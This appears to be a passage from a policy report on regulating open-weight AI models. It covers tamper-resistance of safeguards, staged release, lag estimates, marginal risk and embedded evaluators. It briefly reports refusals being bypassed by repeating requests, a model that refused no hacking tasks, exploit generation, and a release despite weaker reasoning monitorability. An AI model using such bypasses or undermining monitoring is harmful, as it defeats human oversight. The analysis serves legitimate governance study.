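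The same paper cites a review by Casper and others that helps explain why some earlier results looked much better. Researchers who invent a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when outside teams attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred. A provider's claim that its safeguard resists tampering should therefore count for little until someone else has tried to break it. The same caution applies to the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, although the conclusion in *TamperBench* was about defences added after pre-training.

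Post-training seemed to affect tamper resistance in opposite directions in Llama-3 and Qwen3, so results from one model family may not carry over to another.

Some leading open models have few safeguards for attackers to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but AISI got around the refusals by repeating the request a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

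### Releasing in stages

A provider can also open access gradually and observe the effects. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes a tiered approach in which a model becomes more open only as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. The report found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

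Giving the weights to vetted users is riskier than it sounds. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. If a provider gave copies to 200 organisations and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Staging works better if the provider hosts the model through the early stages and publishes the weights last, because it can then learn how people use the model while it can still withhold the weights. The hosted stage won't reveal much about serious attackers, who have good reason to wait for the download, so it should supplement worst-case testing. Filtering is the only one of these measures with good evidence that it still works, at least partly, once someone has downloaded the model and begun to retrain it.

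### Whether wide access is itself foreseeable

Even a provider that never publishes its weights has to consider that other developers will publish models nearly as capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) made a similar comparison for hacking.

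| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

These figures are approximate. The 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grew only because time passed. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because public questions had influenced the open models' training.

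Still, every estimate of the lag is under a year. If a closed model first shows a particular hacking ability in December 2026, a lag of six to seven months implies that anyone could download a comparable model by June or July 2027. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. But even if the lag doubled, the date would move only to about the end of 2027. A provider can reasonably foresee that the capability will spread, even if it can't predict the month.

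A competitor's open release isn't an effect of a closed provider's own model, so it probably doesn't count towards that model's systemic risk. It could still undermine the provider's case for releasing its model. If the provider in the example had argued that few criminals could attack a security supplier, that argument might fail once criminals could download a capable model, and the assistant's client networks would face more attacks.

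The narrow reading of systemic risk would favour the providers of open models. Under that reading, an open model six months behind the leading models might create no systemic risk through hacking, even though its release would give everyone access to its hacking ability without the safeguards. That seems wrong, because the new danger comes from the change in access.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Anyone with the model's weights could attempt the same without a provider watching.

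### The case for open release

According to AISI, open weights let users keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a narrow task, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox and an advocate of open release, adds uses that commercial companies have little reason to support. For example, a broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa use a small model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava without a signal.

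These benefits are hard to quantify. CFG acknowledges that few studies have measured the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, and infers it from related activities. One estimate is that open-source software contributes about 2.2% of GDP in the long run, but ordinary software is only loosely comparable to a model that can write exploits.

Outside scrutiny is a stronger argument here, because much of the evidence about fine-tuning depends on it. Cao and colleagues could look inside 138 fine-tuned models because the original developers had published the weights. A regulator can also test an open model without anyone's permission. But Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included all the training-data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Outsiders can test what information such a model can provide, but they can't easily check a claim about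 how its developer filtered the data.

Defenders of open release also argue that a regulator should count only marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people could already do. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and others set out a way to assess it, which includes identifying the threat, estimating the risk without open models, considering existing defences and asking how easily people could defend against the new danger. They concluded that the research of the time was insufficient to characterise marginal risk. In symbols, with R for expected harm over a given period,

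marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without it)

The risk a model adds to what is already available is the right measure for a single release decision. If ten available models already explain an attack equally well, withholding an eleventh protects nobody. Measuring risk this way also draws attention to defences. In the Firefox case, sending fixes to users sooner would reduce the danger from every model.

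The difficulty is in choosing the baseline. Suppose a release would add 0.12 large incidents a year, and the provider expects a rival to publish an equally capable model three months later. The provider can then claim that its release only brings the danger forward, at a cost of

0.12 × 3/12 = 0.03 incidents

But the rival can make the same calculation about the provider. Each can call its own release nearly harmless because the other is about to publish, even though no harm would result if both held back. The baseline also rises with each release. Five releases that each raise the risk by 10% over the last would together raise it by 61%, though no single increase would look important.

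Comparing only abilities also leaves out price. In AISI's tests, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also weaker, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one run with the closed model. The marginal-risk argument is therefore convincing when a provider can name an open model that is already available, equally capable and about as cheap, but weak when the comparison is with a closed model or one that somebody might release later.

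### What regulators can see

A regulator can best examine a provider's choices before a model is released, and for an open-weight model that may be the only useful time. The AI Office is considering evaluators who would work inside the companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop on "embedded evaluation" in January 2027. Independent evaluators would have employee-like access to a provider's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams in the labs.

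Evaluators with this access could check things that no one can infer from downloaded weights, such as whether a data filter ran as described or whether the provider stopped worst-case fine-tuning too early. They could also read internal deployment logs and learn of new training methods in advance. Once the weights were public, the evaluators would know no more than anyone else about what users did with them.

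The European Commission leaves the difficult terms open. It asks how long evaluators should stay, who should judge their qualifications, when a provider may delay or redact their findings, and whether a report should disclose that a redaction affects its conclusions. Such disclosure seems essential. A provider has a legitimate interest in hiding a training method from competitors, but readers need to know if the evaluator's main evidence has been redacted. The Commission also raises rotation and cooling-off periods, presumably because people who spend a year with a company's staff may come to think like them or hope to be hired.

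Martino Lena's proposed taxonomy of safety decisions would cost less and cover every provider, and the AI Office could use it to compare companies and find outliers. One example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which counted refusals as successes. If a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70% by OpenAI's method and 40% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's method is clearly safer for an open-weight model, since users can remove the refusals. A regulator comparing two companies' scores would need to know which method each had used.

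OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. A taxonomy would record that decision as a judgement that outsiders could challenge, though it wouldn't show whether the decision was wise. Companies might respond with standard phrases, as they often do in securities filings, so the Office would have to question their answers.

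The United Kingdom has less power to demand any of this. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (18 November 2026), lists ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including insufficient safeguards for irreversible release, no statutory access to models and no power to halt deployment. AISI tests models before release only if companies agree. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, then committed to embedded evaluators a few days later.

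*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause giving it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This could help with hosted models, because their owners want British customers, but it would do less about open weights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish theirs. Britain could regulate firms that build on those models in the UK, but it would struggle to make a Chinese company keep its weights private.

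### Registries, platforms and shared information

Because no single body can see every copy, some proposals involve gathering information from the firms that modify, host and study models. A registry of modified models could record the parent model, the kind of training data and the person responsible. It would mainly help with honest mistakes, since criminals wouldn't register. If researchers found that a parent model could leak firewall passwords, its provider could use the registry to warn a security firm that had downloaded and modified the weights.

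A universal registry would also be wasteful. At 15 minutes per entry, registering the 900,000 models that Hugging Face reportedly hosted in early 2025 would take about 130 years of full-time work, mostly on harmless models. A registry limited to models derived from those in a dangerous risk tier would take far less work. It should probably be confidential, because attackers could use a public list of the security products built on one model to find which products a newly discovered flaw in that model would affect.

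Platforms that host models can see some things providers can't, such as who uploads a modified model and how often people download it. Fine-tuned weights usually stay numerically close to the parent model's, so a platform could look for modified copies by comparing weights. Exact file matching would miss most of these copies, because even light fine-tuning changes the file. After finding a copy, the platform could run an automated test of whether it still refuses harmful requests. If 1% of those 900,000 models needed a test, at $5 each, testing would cost $45,000.

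Deciding what to do with the results is harder. Under the Digital Services Act, hosting services must act on notices of illegal content but have no general duty to monitor what they host. A model that has lost its refusals usually isn't illegal. Lawmakers could ban narrow categories, as a UK bill of 2025 proposed for models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. For other models, a warning label or an identity check before download might be more proportionate than a ban, because safety researchers also publish models without refusals to study them. Uploaders could avoid any of these rules by moving to a file-sharing network, though fewer people would find the model there.

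Providers could also tell each other about banned accounts, suspicious fine-tuning data and new ways around safeguards. Privacy law limits what they may share about customers, and competition law limits what rivals may agree about release dates. A provider that receives a warning about an attack also can't later call that attack unforeseeable, so some companies might prefer not to be warned. This is a good reason to require providers of the most capable models to share this information.

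Sending reports through the AI Office would avoid some of these problems, because the Office could remove names and trade secrets before passing on the method. If another provider caught a customer retraining a defensive security model to plan attacks, the provider in the example could test its own model for the same weakness without learning who the customer was or seeing any logs.
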